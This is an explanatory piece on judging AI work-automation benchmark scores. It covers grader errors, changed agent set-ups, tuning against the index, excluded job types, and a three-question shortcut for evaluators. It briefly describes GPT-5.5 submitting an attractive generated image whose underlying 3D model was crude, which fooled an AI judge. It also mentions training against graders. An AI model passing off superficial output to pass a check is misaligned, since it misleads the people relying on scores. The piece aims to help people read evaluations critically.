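The AI judge ranked the models well but overrated the new ones by a factor of two to three, perhaps because AI judges are often poor at using 3D software. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. Anyone who quotes the 41.3% should therefore confirm that people graded the work.

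The set-up also changed (question 2). In 2025 the agents spent an average of $2.34 on each project. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more professional software and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. A buyer who can use the same set-up may not care where the gain came from. But we can't credit the whole rise to better models without testing an old model in the new set-up.

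Question 9 is only partly settled. The private projects prevent direct training on the test. But the Center for AI Safety kept the reviewing agent because it worked especially well on this index. Developers also now quote the index when they release a model, which gives them a reason to tune for it.

The 41.3% is also a share of only some remote work. The index leaves out jobs that involve talking to clients or working in a team, along with back-end programming and other work that evaluators can't easily check in a browser. It also leaves out most content writing, because AI could already do much of it, so the exclusions don't all bias the figure upward.

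A second measure is Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the best models at the time, scored 65% on average against a rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later found that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is consistent with the index, where Fable 5.2 fails most projects, but it can't confirm the size of the rise without scores for the 2025 agents on the same tasks.

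AI systems can probably now do a large minority of these projects to a standard that clients would accept, up from very few a year earlier. The sampling error understates the uncertainty about the exact share.

### When there is time for only three questions

When time is short, the most useful questions are how much selection or training used the grader (9), whether the gain carries over to another measure (11), and what the passing work looks like (12). Question 1 takes almost no extra time, because anyone who relies on a score has to know what they want from the system.

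The answer to question 9 determines how suspicious to be of a score gain at the start. If nobody has optimized against the grader, its errors probably affect the old and new versions in similar ways, so the comparison may be sound even if both scores are too high. If the new version was heavily trained against the grader, the gain in capability is unproven until the answer to one of the other two questions supports it.

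Reading the work should count most, because it can reveal missing requirements, wrong answers and padding. If ten of 20 randomly chosen passes are wrong, the score is unreliable even if the answers to the other questions are good. If all 20 are right, the share of passing work that is wrong is probably below 14%. The reader has to be able to recognise wrong work, which for code usually means running it on some difficult input.

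A second measure matters most when the reader can't judge the work, or when it looks fine but may not help anyone.

If the score is surprisingly low, as Claude Opus 4.5's first CORE-Bench score was, it makes more sense to read the failures.
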